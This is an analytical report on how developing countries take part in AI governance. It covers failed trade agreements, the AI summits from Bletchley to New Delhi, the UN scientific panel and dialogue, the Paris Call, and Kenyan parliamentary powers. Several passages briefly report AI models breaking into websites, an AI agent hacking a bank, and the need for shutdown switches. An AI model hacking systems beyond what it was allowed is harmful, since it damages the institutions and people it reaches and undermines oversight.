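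At the WTO's 2003 conference in Cancún, an alliance of 90 African, Caribbean, Pacific and least developed countries refused to negotiate on investment, according to Third World Network, a campaigning organisation. The WTO records that its members dropped the subject in August 2004. Including developing countries therefore gave them the means to refuse instead of securing their commitment, and they presumably saw this as a success.

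A much more modest investment agreement later won the support of 131 WTO members, 94 of them developing countries (Sauvant and Aggarwal, 2026, *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*). It covers transparency and simpler procedures, but leaves out market access, investor protection and investors' right to sue governments. In March 2026 India alone blocked its adoption. India had already made similar reforms at home, and Sauvant and Aggarwal think it objected in principle to some WTO members making rules without the rest.

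This history complicates the claim that small groups agree faster. Twenty-nine fairly similar governments failed to agree on an ambitious text, while 131 very different ones agreed on a modest one. The WTO's consensus rule, which lets any member block a decision, stopped the 131. Organisers of an AI forum choose its decision rule separately from whom they invite, so they could invite a hundred governments and still let the willing ones go ahead. India's complaint about the investment agreement would then apply to AI as well.

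### The counterfeiting agreement

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement was meant to strengthen the enforcement of intellectual property rights. The US trade representative's *Joint Press Statement of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement Negotiating Parties* (2011) lists eleven parties. All were rich countries or the EU, except Mexico and Morocco. Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigned against the treaty, objects in *What's (still) wrong with ACTA* that the negotiators excluded developing countries even though the new rules were aimed at them. Some of those countries protested at the WTO, while campaigners and members of the European Parliament protested elsewhere, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Trading's End* (2011).

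The treaty's biggest setback came in July 2012, when the European Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. David Martin, the member who had recommended rejection, said the text was too vague and could endanger civil liberties, according to the Parliament's press release. The interests of poorer countries may have played some part, since Jasserand (2012), in *European Parliament*, lists the Development Committee among five committees that had opposed the treaty. But more than two million people had signed a petition against it, and European protesters were mostly worried about their own freedoms online.

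Even that vote did not legally end the treaty. The treaty needed only six ratifications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Proposed Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement*, and ten negotiating parties remained without the EU. Those ten could have brought it into force without any new members, but only Japan ratified it. The legal scholar Peter Yu called it a "country club agreement" and a bad one, so he thought it had faults besides its exclusivity.

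In both cases, excluding legislators and citizens of the negotiating countries did the most harm, and many of them learned the details from leaks. Henderson denies that the OECD kept the investment talks secret, but he agrees that governments should have consulted more widely. Neither case shows that excluded developing countries can defeat an agreement among rich ones, but they can decline to join it, which matters a great deal if the agreement is worth little without them.

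### Rules that spread from a small group

The EU wrote its General Data Protection Regulation without seeking other countries' agreement. The law covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU, and it restricts transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection. Other governments therefore had a commercial reason to pass similar laws, and Kenya did so in 2019. Adan accepts this as a precedent for rules spreading from a small group. But it is a poor precedent for giving other countries influence over those rules, since Kenya took on duties that European legislators had designed for European regulators.

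The minimum tax, by contrast, began as a discussion within the OECD and the G20 and expanded to more than 130 countries, Adan notes. Developing countries joined the talks before the terms were final, so this is partly an example of inclusion in stages. The deal sets a minimum tax rate of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies. If a company pays less in one country, another country can collect the difference, so a government that stays out of the deal can't easily undercut the rest.

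Kenya and Nigeria declined to join the 2021 deal on a global minimum tax. African governments then led a successful push at the UN General Assembly for talks on a separate tax convention. The deal is therefore evidence that rules can spread from a small group, and that dissatisfied countries will look for a rival forum.

Both sets of rules can work while some countries stay outside, and certain AI rules could too. If the United States and China both required developers to test frontier models before release, Fiji's absence would barely weaken the requirement. The case for a very wide table is strongest for risks like those from biological design tools, Adan's example. These AI tools can help design biological molecules, including dangerous ones, and need comparatively little compute. If one country fails to stop someone from publishing a dangerous tool, people everywhere can use it.

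### What open-weight models change

In 2023 Adan predicted that AI capabilities would spread. By late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was only months behind the leading proprietary models, and people in Lagos or Lima could retrain it to weaken its safeguards.

Adan expected capabilities to spread because development would get cheaper, knowledge would circulate and key resources would become free online. Free resources seem to have mattered most for models near the frontier. A few companies, mainly Chinese, build these models and publish their weights, while most countries still can't build their own. An agreement to hold back the weights of a dangerous model would therefore depend far more on China and the United States than on Kenya. Chinese open-weight models thus strengthen the case for a small forum to decide on releases, provided that China is in it.

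The case for wider participation is stronger after a model is released, because the developer no longer controls it and the remaining defences are in the countries where people use it. These defences include police who investigate fraud, regulators who supervise hosting companies, and laboratories that check orders for dangerous DNA. But attending a summit does not give a government any of them. If one failure is enough to cause a disaster, a state that signs an agreement but has no investigators adds little protection.

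Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, suggests that effectiveness is perhaps the strongest argument for involving more countries, because AI, like pandemics and terrorism, needs a global response. He also points out that a few private companies make many of the most important decisions, including what to build, how quickly, and when to release it. Involving more governments would not change those decisions unless those governments could influence the companies or the states that host them.

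*Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a paper by Podar, Baffour and other young advocates from several developing countries, adds that companies could exploit countries with weak rules. It compares this with the 1980s and 1990s, when rich countries shipped toxic waste to poorer ones until governments agreed the Basel Convention. The comparison fits the sale of AI products better than the building of frontier models. A company might sell a badly tested recruitment tool where nobody will check it, but it is unlikely to train a frontier model in a country without the necessary power and chips.

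### Rivals, expertise and fairness

Adan warned that China would fill the gap if Western governments neglected developing countries. She cited its Belt and Road infrastructure programme and an AI study group in BRICS, a bloc that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. China and the United States have both since offered developing countries AI technology and training. But countries can take part in more than one forum. India, for example, belongs to BRICS and also hosted the 2026 summit in the series that Britain began.

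Open-weight models weaken this premise further. A ministry can download a capable Chinese model and adapt it, and so come to depend on Chinese AI without joining any Chinese-led body. Offering its government a seat at a summit would do little to reduce that dependence. The government may also have no more say over Moonshot's next release than over OpenAI's, so relying on Chinese AI would not make it more included in AI governance either.

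The premise about expertise is easier to support. Adan mentions skills gained in data labelling, and problems with AI that rich countries meet less often. Podar and colleagues point to Kenya's experience with the mobile money service M-Pesa. They cite research which found that mobile money had lifted 194,000 households, about 2% of the country's total, out of poverty. Mobile money also brought new kinds of fraud and opaque pricing, which Kenyan officials had to learn to handle. That knowledge would help anyone who expects criminals to use AI agents for financial scams. However, a forum could get much of it by inviting Kenyan fraud specialists, without giving the Kenyan government a vote.

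Fairness requires more than consultation with experts. If a model sold worldwide can spread disinformation in Ghana or put Filipino call-centre staff out of work, the people there have a claim to be heard, whether or not their government has anything useful to teach. This claim doesn't depend on predictions about treaties or rivals, so the failed agreements don't weaken it. But it doesn't establish how much say they should have. Adan asks only for a place in the discussions, which is far less than the veto India used at the WTO.

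### Whose harms count as safety

Some African researchers think a place in the discussions would achieve little unless their subject changes too. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping to build a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how institutions use a system and whether the people affected can challenge the result. Orembo's examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, a digital identity programme that citizens can't refuse in practice, and automated welfare decisions with no right of appeal.

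Orembo accepts that frontier risks are legitimate but objects that international safety work increasingly measures these and overlooks the others, so a model could pass every frontier test and still do harm in Nairobi. Delegates from developing countries attended the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva in July 2026, and one from Pakistan complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards. But the organisers framed the safety session around making national rules compatible, which assumes that governments already agree on what safety means.

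Orembo also questions whether the usual remedies work in every country. A transparency report can lead to action where courts function, data protection authorities have real powers, and journalists can investigate what companies disclose, but the same report may have no effect where these institutions are weak.

One reply is that different harms need different forums. Chesterman argues that existing human rights and product liability laws can deal with bias and ordinary safety failures, and that the real global gap is the lack of red lines for AI that humans could not control. For example, a Kenyan regulator doesn't need a treaty to stop a Kenyan bank from using an unfair credit score. This reply is persuasive for products that domestic institutions buy and operate, but it assumes working courts and regulators, which Orembo finds are missing in many places.

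Velasco, Martinet and many co-authors, including Adan, also defend a narrow agenda in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025). They argue that no forum other than the summits concentrates on the most capable AI, and that adding general topics such as misinformation could draw the summits into much broader disputes. As a compromise, they propose two tracks. A core group would discuss the governance of advanced AI, and a wider group would discuss its benefits and effects on society. The core group would choose the hosts and set its own agenda.

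This would protect the focus on frontier risks, but it would also send most developing countries to the track where nobody negotiates the safety rules. How many are left out depends largely on how countries qualify for the core group. Two of the possible criteria Velasco and colleagues suggest, AI capability and jurisdiction over leading developers, would exclude nearly all developing countries. Another, regulatory frameworks still in development, could give Kenya or Brazil a claim to join.

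Some harms don't fit on either side of Orembo's distinction. The UN's scientific panel, in findings that Orembo cites, described AI translations that mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. The harm occurs when a clinic relies on the translation, but the fault is in the model, and the developer is best placed to fix it. A regulator in Malawi can warn clinics or ban the product, but it can't retrain the model. There is a strong case for including such failures in international testing, even in a forum that concentrates on frontier models, and a weaker one for including discrimination by a local lender.

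Orembo thinks African governments that stay outside the network of safety institutes lose a chance to shape the agenda and to test foreign systems. Africa needs seats, but it also needs institutions that can produce their own evidence. A delegate with test results showing that a medical model fails in Hausa is much more likely to change an agenda than one who can only object to it.

### Weak institutions at home

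In *Priorities for Africa*, Tombe and Kilungu (2026) argue that global governance is necessary but not sufficient, because people experience the harms of AI locally and only national institutions can enforce most remedies. They add that the state itself is sometimes responsible for the harm.

Tombe and Kilungu's main example is the Kenyan protest movement of June 2024 against a bill that would have raised taxes on everyday goods. Activists built a chatbot that explained the bill clause by clause, and used AI translation to reach people in many of the country's languages. Networks of accounts, many created that June and July, spread pro-government messages with AI-generated images, some showing protesters waving Russian flags. Tombe and Kilungu also blame the government for an internet shutdown, and note accusations that it abducted online critics.

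In Ethiopia, a former state minister shared an AI-generated video that celebrated a new dam and urged the country to acquire the Eritrean port of Assab. No frontier safety agreement would have prevented either episode, because image generators are widely available and the people who misused them had political protection or expected to have it. The African Union's AI strategy calls for independent oversight bodies, but Tombe and Kilungu find that none yet exists. The existing task forces and councils belong to the governments they would have to investigate.

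Tombe and Kilungu argue that even a government with only three competent AI officials should keep some of them abroad rather than all at home, for two reasons. International forums can give poorer countries technical knowledge they would struggle to develop alone. And no African state can regulate autonomous weapons by itself, because armies and armed groups could acquire them across borders. Only 25 African states belong to the UN convention under which governments discuss these weapons. In 2024, 17 took part in its meetings, and the African Union did not attend.

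Even stronger national institutions would also have limited power over foreign companies. A Kenyan court can order a Kenyan ministry to stop using an AI system, but it would find it much harder to make a Californian company disclose its test results. For that, Kenya needs help from the company's home government, an agreement with other states, or enough combined market power with them to bargain with the company.

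The Kenyan case raises another problem for Adan's point about fairness. She argues that the people affected by AI deserve a say, but an international forum normally gives the seat to their government. Delegates from a government that cuts off the internet during protests may not speak for the protesters. Sending legislators, including opposition members, would not fully solve this, but it would bring in people whom the executive did not choose.

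## What the United Nations and the AI summits offer developing countries

Internationally, governments discuss frontier AI mainly at AI summits and at the UN. At a summit, the host government decides whom to invite, what to discuss and who may stay for the sensitive sessions. At the UN, every member state has a seat by right and one vote in the General Assembly. More developing countries now take part in both. In November 2023, 28 countries backed the first summit's declaration, and in July 2026, 163 sent delegations to the first UN dialogue on AI governance.

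### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Kenya and Nigeria signed the Bletchley Declaration on the summit's first day, along with 26 other countries and the EU. The second day was smaller and mostly closed. Governments from the G7 and the EU, along with Australia, South Korea and Singapore, agreed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and other companies to test new models before and after release, according to Prothom Alo's *UN chief leads calls for ‘united’ response to AI threats*. The hosts did not invite China to the sensitive discussions that day, and no African or Latin American government was part of the testing deal.

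The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, also focused on safety. UN Secretary-General António Guterres used it to ask for an international scientific panel, a regular dialogue on governance, common standards, and money to help developing countries get computing power and take part in making the rules (Daily Tribune, *AI rules, safety, guardrails needed*, 2024).

France and India co-organised the Paris summit of February 2025, which had a broader agenda. Fifty-eight countries backed a statement calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). China, India and the African Union Commission signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The AI Action Summit's published list of signatories also includes Brazil, Chile and Djibouti. Support for the summit series had grown among developing countries, but it no longer included the United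 States, the country with the most frontier developers, at least for that year.

The fourth summit, held in India from 16 to 20 February 2026, was the first in a developing country. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, reports that more than half a million people attended in person, as did delegations from more than a hundred countries and international organisations. By March, 92 countries had signed the New Delhi Declaration, this time including both the United States and China. The first of its seven themes is "democratising AI resources", which means widening access to resources such as computing power and data. Others cover economic growth, skills, science and secure AI.

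Delegates in New Delhi also produced a charter on spreading access to AI, a shared collection of successful uses, a collection of testing tools and benchmarks, and a network of scientific institutions. The declaration only "takes note" of these, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a document without endorsing it, so a government could sign without promising to support any of the projects.

The signatories may also have understood some words differently. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) point out that the White House and American AI companies increasingly use "sovereignty" to promote American products over Chinese ones. An Indian official might mean by it having Indian models. Hickok and colleagues warn that Global Majority countries could end up renting models from large technology companies under a declaration that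 was supposed to make them more independent.

They also found that wider attendance did little to widen participation in decisions. India accredited civil society events and included them in the main programme more than earlier hosts had. But civil society representatives could not attend on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present. Discussions among academics and campaigners had little connection to the talks in which governments settled the outcomes.

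The summits have no secretariat, no agreed way of choosing hosts and no system for checking whether anyone keeps the promises made at the last one. Each host can therefore change the summit's focus. Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva in the first half of 2027, and Hickok and colleagues doubt that India's emphasis on developing countries will continue there. The United Arab Emirates has said it will host in 2028, though as of April 2026 nobody had confirmed this.

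### What companies promised in New Delhi

Frontier developers and Indian AI companies made two promises in the separate New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. They promised to help people understand how AI is used in practice, so that governments have data to base policy on. They also promised to strengthen tests of how well their systems work across languages, cultures and real situations.

The first commitment could be useful to a labour ministry, because developers can see which tasks people give their models and few governments have comparable data. Its usefulness depends largely on how detailed the published data are. A single figure for Africa would be of little use to Kenya, but a breakdown of how Kenyan accountants and call-centre staff use a model could help officials decide what training to pay for. The second commitment addresses the models' weak coverage of many languages.

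Neither commitment is legally binding. According to the South Centre, companies are expected to report their progress through existing channels such as the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima Process. That framework is also voluntary. Companies can choose what to include in their reports, and one that reports nothing would face embarrassment at most.

There is little evidence so far that the summit's promises have been kept. In April 2026 Hickok and colleagues described several of the summit's initiatives as still in their early stages, and the South Centre's brief, published in mid-May, explains how companies are supposed to report but lists no results. Even a good report would not show that the commitments had caused the work it described, because developers already had commercial reasons to study their users and improve their models' Hindi before February 2026. A company could satisfy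 both commitments by describing work it had already planned. The 2027 summit is the obvious occasion to ask companies what they have done, but the Swiss hosts have no duty to put the question on the agenda.

### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance come from the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly set their terms of reference in August 2025. The Panel's job is to assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI by analysing existing research, and to help improve programmes that build countries' capacity. Some commentators compare it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports have guided government policy on climate.

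The UN's open call for members drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). After an independent review, a list of 40 went to the General Assembly, which approved it on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Members serve for three years. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

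ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies, says the Panel's members come from every region but gives no figures for each. Those figures would show whose experience the Panel can draw on, but not how much power each region has, because members serve as individuals. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, for example, serves as a researcher and does not take instructions from the South African government. His presence still affects what the Panel notices. In November he was the member who explained that models perform worse, and may be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles.

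The Panel published a preliminary report about a week before the Geneva meeting. In it, the Panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, either through malicious users or on its own, and was developing faster than governments could adapt, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The report gives ministries without AI specialists a free assessment from a body their own governments had a vote in creating, which most developing countries did not have in 2023.

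But the Panel's mandate covers existing research, and the companies hold much of the relevant evidence on frontier models. The mandate gives the Panel no power to demand test results. Gaps in the published literature also limit the Panel's work, because it can point them out but has no data of its own to fill them.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue is a recurring meeting where governments and others discuss cooperation on AI and share what has worked. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first one, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations. More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written submissions. According to ITU, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

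The co-chairs arranged the discussion around four themes:

- the opportunities AI offers and its social, economic and cultural effects;
- the divides between countries in access, skills and digital infrastructure;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including how to make national approaches compatible;
- human rights, transparency and human oversight.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports the official count as 163 national delegations, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. The EU's diplomatic service gave higher figures in EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), with more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. On either count, far more governments took part in the Dialogue than in the AI summits.

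Guterres later said that 111 of the countries at the Dialogue had never before taken part in discussions on AI governance, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. This cannot be literally true. It would mean that only 52 of the 163 delegations had any previous experience, but 92 countries had signed the New Delhi Declaration a few months earlier, and at least 60 or so of them must have been in Geneva, since only about 30 UN members were absent. Guterres was presumably using a narrower definition of taking part. His figure is close to the 118 countries that had joined none of the seven initiatives in the UN advisory body's 2024 count, but this does not show that the Dialogue brought in nearly all of them. The Dialogue did widen participation, though probably by less than his figure suggests.

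The co-chairs observed four areas of "emerging convergence" in a summary of the meeting written in their own names. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them. The first is that AI could do a great deal for development if countries build the capacity to use it and don't just get access to it. The second is that gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine who can develop and govern AI, so investment and cooperation must continue. The third is that human rights, especially the protection of children, need attention at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a useful place to meet because every state belongs to it.

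These points leave out everything that would have caused a dispute, such as who pays or which companies must disclose what. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

### What the equal seat was worth

ITU said that the Dialogue gave every government an equal seat and let developing countries shape its outcomes. ITU was part of the secretariat that ran the meeting, so it had an interest in presenting the meeting well, but some evidence supports its claim. Many developing countries' governments wanted to talk about capacity before safety. In January the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, had raised its members' lack of infrastructure, connectivity and skills. Opportunity and access came first on the programme, and the co-chairs' point that access alone is not enough matches what the South Centre told the meeting. By contrast,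 the hosts at Bletchley Park had built their agenda around risks from the most advanced models.

Developing countries gain less from influencing an agenda when the meeting can't decide anything. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, object that the UN has no legal authority to turn these discussions into enforceable commitments. Researchers and campaigners had already documented many of the harms that delegates described, so another forum for describing them adds little. Aneja and Gupta also criticise both the Dialogue and the Panel's report for rarely naming those responsible, whether frontier companies or governments that use AI in harmful ways. Military use and domestic surveillance were largely missing from the discussion. Some governments probably preferred to avoid these subjects, since a state that asks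 for more computing power may also be using AI to watch its opponents.

The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes" in place of declarations. Its seven priorities include developing countries' control over how others use their national data, a fund for AI infrastructure, mandatory sharing of technology, and a substantive role in setting safety standards and evaluation methods. Aneja and Gupta are more sceptical about part of this programme. They think UN bodies too readily assume that more AI is good for development, and that the emphasis on access hides who profits when an unreliable technology spreads. For example, a health ministry that follows the South Centre would seek money for an AI system, while one persuaded by Aneja and Gupta would first ask for evidence that the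 system helps patients.

The South Centre also points to the difficulty of obtaining visas for Geneva and New York, the sites of the first two Dialogues. It wants the third held in a developing country and money set aside for delegates from poorer states. Five civil society coalitions reported similar problems in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They found too few women and Indigenous people represented and too few chances for governments to talk directly with other participants. They also asked organisers to confirm speakers properly and give two weeks' notice of changes, which matters to people who need a visa and a grant to attend.

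The United States took little or no part. Aneja and Gupta see some benefit in this, since it left more room for countries that larger powers usually crowd out. But the US government is best placed to compel the leading developers, so Kenya and Nepal still have to persuade it separately, whatever they agree in Geneva.

The General Assembly makes most of the decisions that are within the UN's power. Each country has an equal vote there, which has mattered because developing countries are a majority and helped create both the Panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly approved the Panel's members despite two votes against, which a forum working by consensus could not have done. By August 2025, UN members had agreed to the first two of the four things Guterres requested in Seoul.

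The United Nations and the AI summits have not provided the money for AI capacity in developing countries. In New Delhi, Guterres proposed a $3 billion fund for this purpose, and in Geneva he said he would urge the General Assembly to create it. He was still proposing it in November, and the fund had no named donors. A majority of member states can create a committee even if a few rich states object, but it can't easily make those states pay into a voluntary fund.

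The Panel and the Dialogue also have no enforcement powers, such as the power to inspect or fine developers. Aneja and Gupta suggest that the Dialogue should set clearer expectations of companies and give national regulators practical tools, such as standard disclosure requirements, procurement rules and procedures for reporting incidents. This seems the most promising of the proposed reforms. A regulator in Ghana could write a UN model clause into its own contracts without American consent, and companies would find it harder to refuse a clause that many countries used. Aneja and Gupta also suggest permanent regional meetings with the resources to set priorities, which would reduce the need to travel to Geneva.

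### The Paris Call

Four months after the Dialogue, President Emmanuel Macron of France held a much smaller meeting on 9 November 2026. About fifty people attended in person or by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

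The first signers were the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway and the heads of ten companies. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four non-governmental organisations also signed. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign.

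Bahrain, a rich Gulf state, was the only one of the six governments from outside Europe and North America. Sierra Leone's leader attended but was not among the first signers. France had included India, Kenya, Brazil and Egypt in the G7's discussions at Évian in June, according to Brookings, and the November meeting continued those contacts. But ABC Color's list of the heads of state and government attending in November includes none from those four countries.

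The text contains much that a developing country would want. Developers promise to publish what they know about their models' abilities, limits and risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to have ways of shutting them down. The signers also plan a public collection of test results in a standard format, without sensitive details. A regulator in Freetown could use it to compare two products before a ministry bought either. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

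All of this is voluntary. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the declaration's contents, but that they would not work without regulators to follow them up. As a remedy, Macron argued two weeks later that companies should have to accept the principles to gain access to markets. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Making market access conditional would work best for governments with large markets.

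At the Paris meeting, Macron obtained specific promises from several companies that could carry them out, but few developing countries were present. Many developing countries attended the Geneva Dialogue, where no company promised anything comparable. A developing country that joins the Paris Call now can help decide how the signers put it into practice, including what the public collection of test results contains, but others have already written the text.

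### A global framework within a year

Guterres tried to combine the two approaches at a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026, up from about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. He attributed governments' growing concern partly to recent incidents in which AI models had broken into websites.

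Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of frontier models. But when he spoke to reporters at the close of the summit, he asked states to "begin discussions" on such a framework, according to dpa-AFX, which would be much easier to do because a few meetings would be enough.

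Gill described the framework as a structure that countries could use to build their own safety institutions, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. It would not be a treaty or a regulation. Many countries have little to build on. He cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Shared procedures for reporting AI incidents would be of limited use to a government that has no staff to receive the reports.

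The timetable is also hard to believe. UN members took eleven months after adopting the Global Digital Compact to agree the terms of reference for a panel and a dialogue, neither of which has any power over companies. Independent oversight of frontier models is much more contentious. Guterres allowed a year for the effort but leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to lead it for nearly all of that time. The New York Dialogue in May, about halfway through that period, will be an early sign of whether governments have started negotiating.

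Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that the hosts' closing statement was a political appeal with no firm funding, and that there was no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Norway and Finland have issued a separate call for control of frontier models, which Gill said had the support of 32 states and the European Commission. Those states could begin drafting without the United States and China, but an oversight body that neither country accepted would have trouble inspecting the most important models.

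Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, who hosted the Bridgetown summit, agreed when asked that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government needed an emergency switch to cut off a model. She wanted the switch to be a condition of purchase. Barbados could put that condition into its own laws and contracts without waiting for the UN, but it would have to find suppliers willing to accept it from a country of fewer than 300,000 people.

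## What a national parliament can do about AI built abroad

A parliament in Africa or the Caribbean can decide what its own government buys, how people in the country may use AI, and what a foreign company must do to sell there, though it can't make a Californian company retrain a model. Mottley's emergency switch would be a condition for selling in the country.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments, had recorded some parliamentary action on AI policy in 57 countries by late 2025, according to its *Global legislators call for AI guardrails*. The IPU has 183 member parliaments, so roughly a third were active. But action can mean an inquiry, a working group or a policy discussion, and many of the 57 countries have passed no AI law. In July 2026, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, who chairs the communications committee in South Africa's National Assembly,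 said that 33 of 178 countries had enacted AI legislation, most of them in the EU (ITWeb, 2026).

Parliaments also use AI in their own work. Kenya's Parliament wants an AI-powered portal to process public submissions on bills, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). South Africa's parliament is exploring AI for transcription and interpretation between languages, and Irish MPs use Microsoft Copilot under controlled conditions, according to IPU's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026), the record of a webinar in May. These tools may save staff time, but they put no duty on any developer. Using them also makes parliaments customers of companies they may later want to regulate.

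### How far each power reaches

Legislation can cover foreign companies that serve people in the country, as the EU's data protection law does. At a hearing in late November 2026, the chair of a Kenyan parliamentary committee asked how the country would manage lawsuits involving foreign technology companies. Officials replied that the Data Protection Act of 2019 already covers foreign companies that process Kenyans' personal information, according to The Standard's *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears*. *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Kenya's draft AI policy would also cover foreign AI systems whose outputs people use in Kenya. Neither the Act nor the policy solves the problem of enforcement. To enforce its rules against a foreign company, a government needs leverage, such as a local office, a reseller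 or a market the company does not want to lose.

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, which a Senate committee has advised against passing, would face this problem. It would create an AI Commissioner with powers to require information from AI providers, inspect their systems and summon witnesses, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). Obstructing the Commissioner, for instance by failing to submit a required report, would carry a fine of up to 1 million shillings (roughly $8,000), up to six months in prison, or both. The threat of prison might worry a manager in Nairobi, but a frontier developer with no staff in Kenya could choose to pay the relatively small fine and keep its test results private.

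Legislators can also strike down rules that ministers make under existing laws. In September 2026 Kenya's Senate annulled three sets of transport regulations because the public had too little say in them, allAfrica reports. The AI Bill would leave much of its detail to regulations, including how to classify risks and conduct audits, and the Senate could annul those too.

A parliament can use its budget powers to refuse to pay for an AI system, attach conditions to the money, or fund people to check what ministries buy. These powers affect a developer only as a supplier to the government, and only while the government wants its product. Kenya's 2026/27 budget sets aside no money for developing or regulating AI, although the tax authority and the health ministry already use AI.

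Parliaments have the most control over their own governments' ministries. A committee can summon officials and ask which AI systems they use, what they paid and who is responsible for mistakes. But Moses Wetang'ula, the Speaker of Kenya's National Assembly, warned in January 2026 that excessive summonses could paralyse public institutions, according to allAfrica.

A parliamentary inquiry can hear from patients, teachers and local software developers as well as ministries, and put their evidence on the public record. A foreign executive can usually decline to attend if the company has no presence in the country. Some companies will come anyway, because they want government contracts or hope to influence a coming law.

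Many parliaments must also approve a treaty before their government can ratify it. They can reject or delay the text, but usually only after negotiators have finished it. Parliaments have rarely used this power on AI because most international AI agreements are declarations. A government could sign the New Delhi Declaration or the Paris Call without a vote in parliament.

Legislators can turn a voluntary promise into national law. The UN Development Programme's *Empowering parliaments to shape our digital future* (2025) argues that well-informed MPs are needed to bring international agreements into national regulation. For example, companies that signed the Paris Call promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models. A parliament could bar ministries from buying any model whose developer refuses this.

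### A health ministry buys a frontier model

Kenya's Ministry of Health already uses AI-assisted chest X-rays to detect tuberculosis. Suppose it also buys access to a frontier model through an API to help nurses in rural clinics summarise patients' notes and check treatments. The ministry's software would send each nurse's question, with the relevant notes, to the developer's servers, which are probably abroad.

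Parliament has the most influence before the ministry signs the contract. The Standard reported that participants at a Kenyan parliamentary webinar in September 2026 discussed a roadmap with interim rules for buying AI, impact assessments, and named officials responsible for each system. Riskier systems could later need certification and published audits. For the nurses' system, a law could also require a trial in a few clinics and a backup for when the connection fails. The ministry should also get advance notice of any change to the model, because the developer can replace it on its own servers. Otherwise, nurses might by June be using a different version from the one doctors approved in March.

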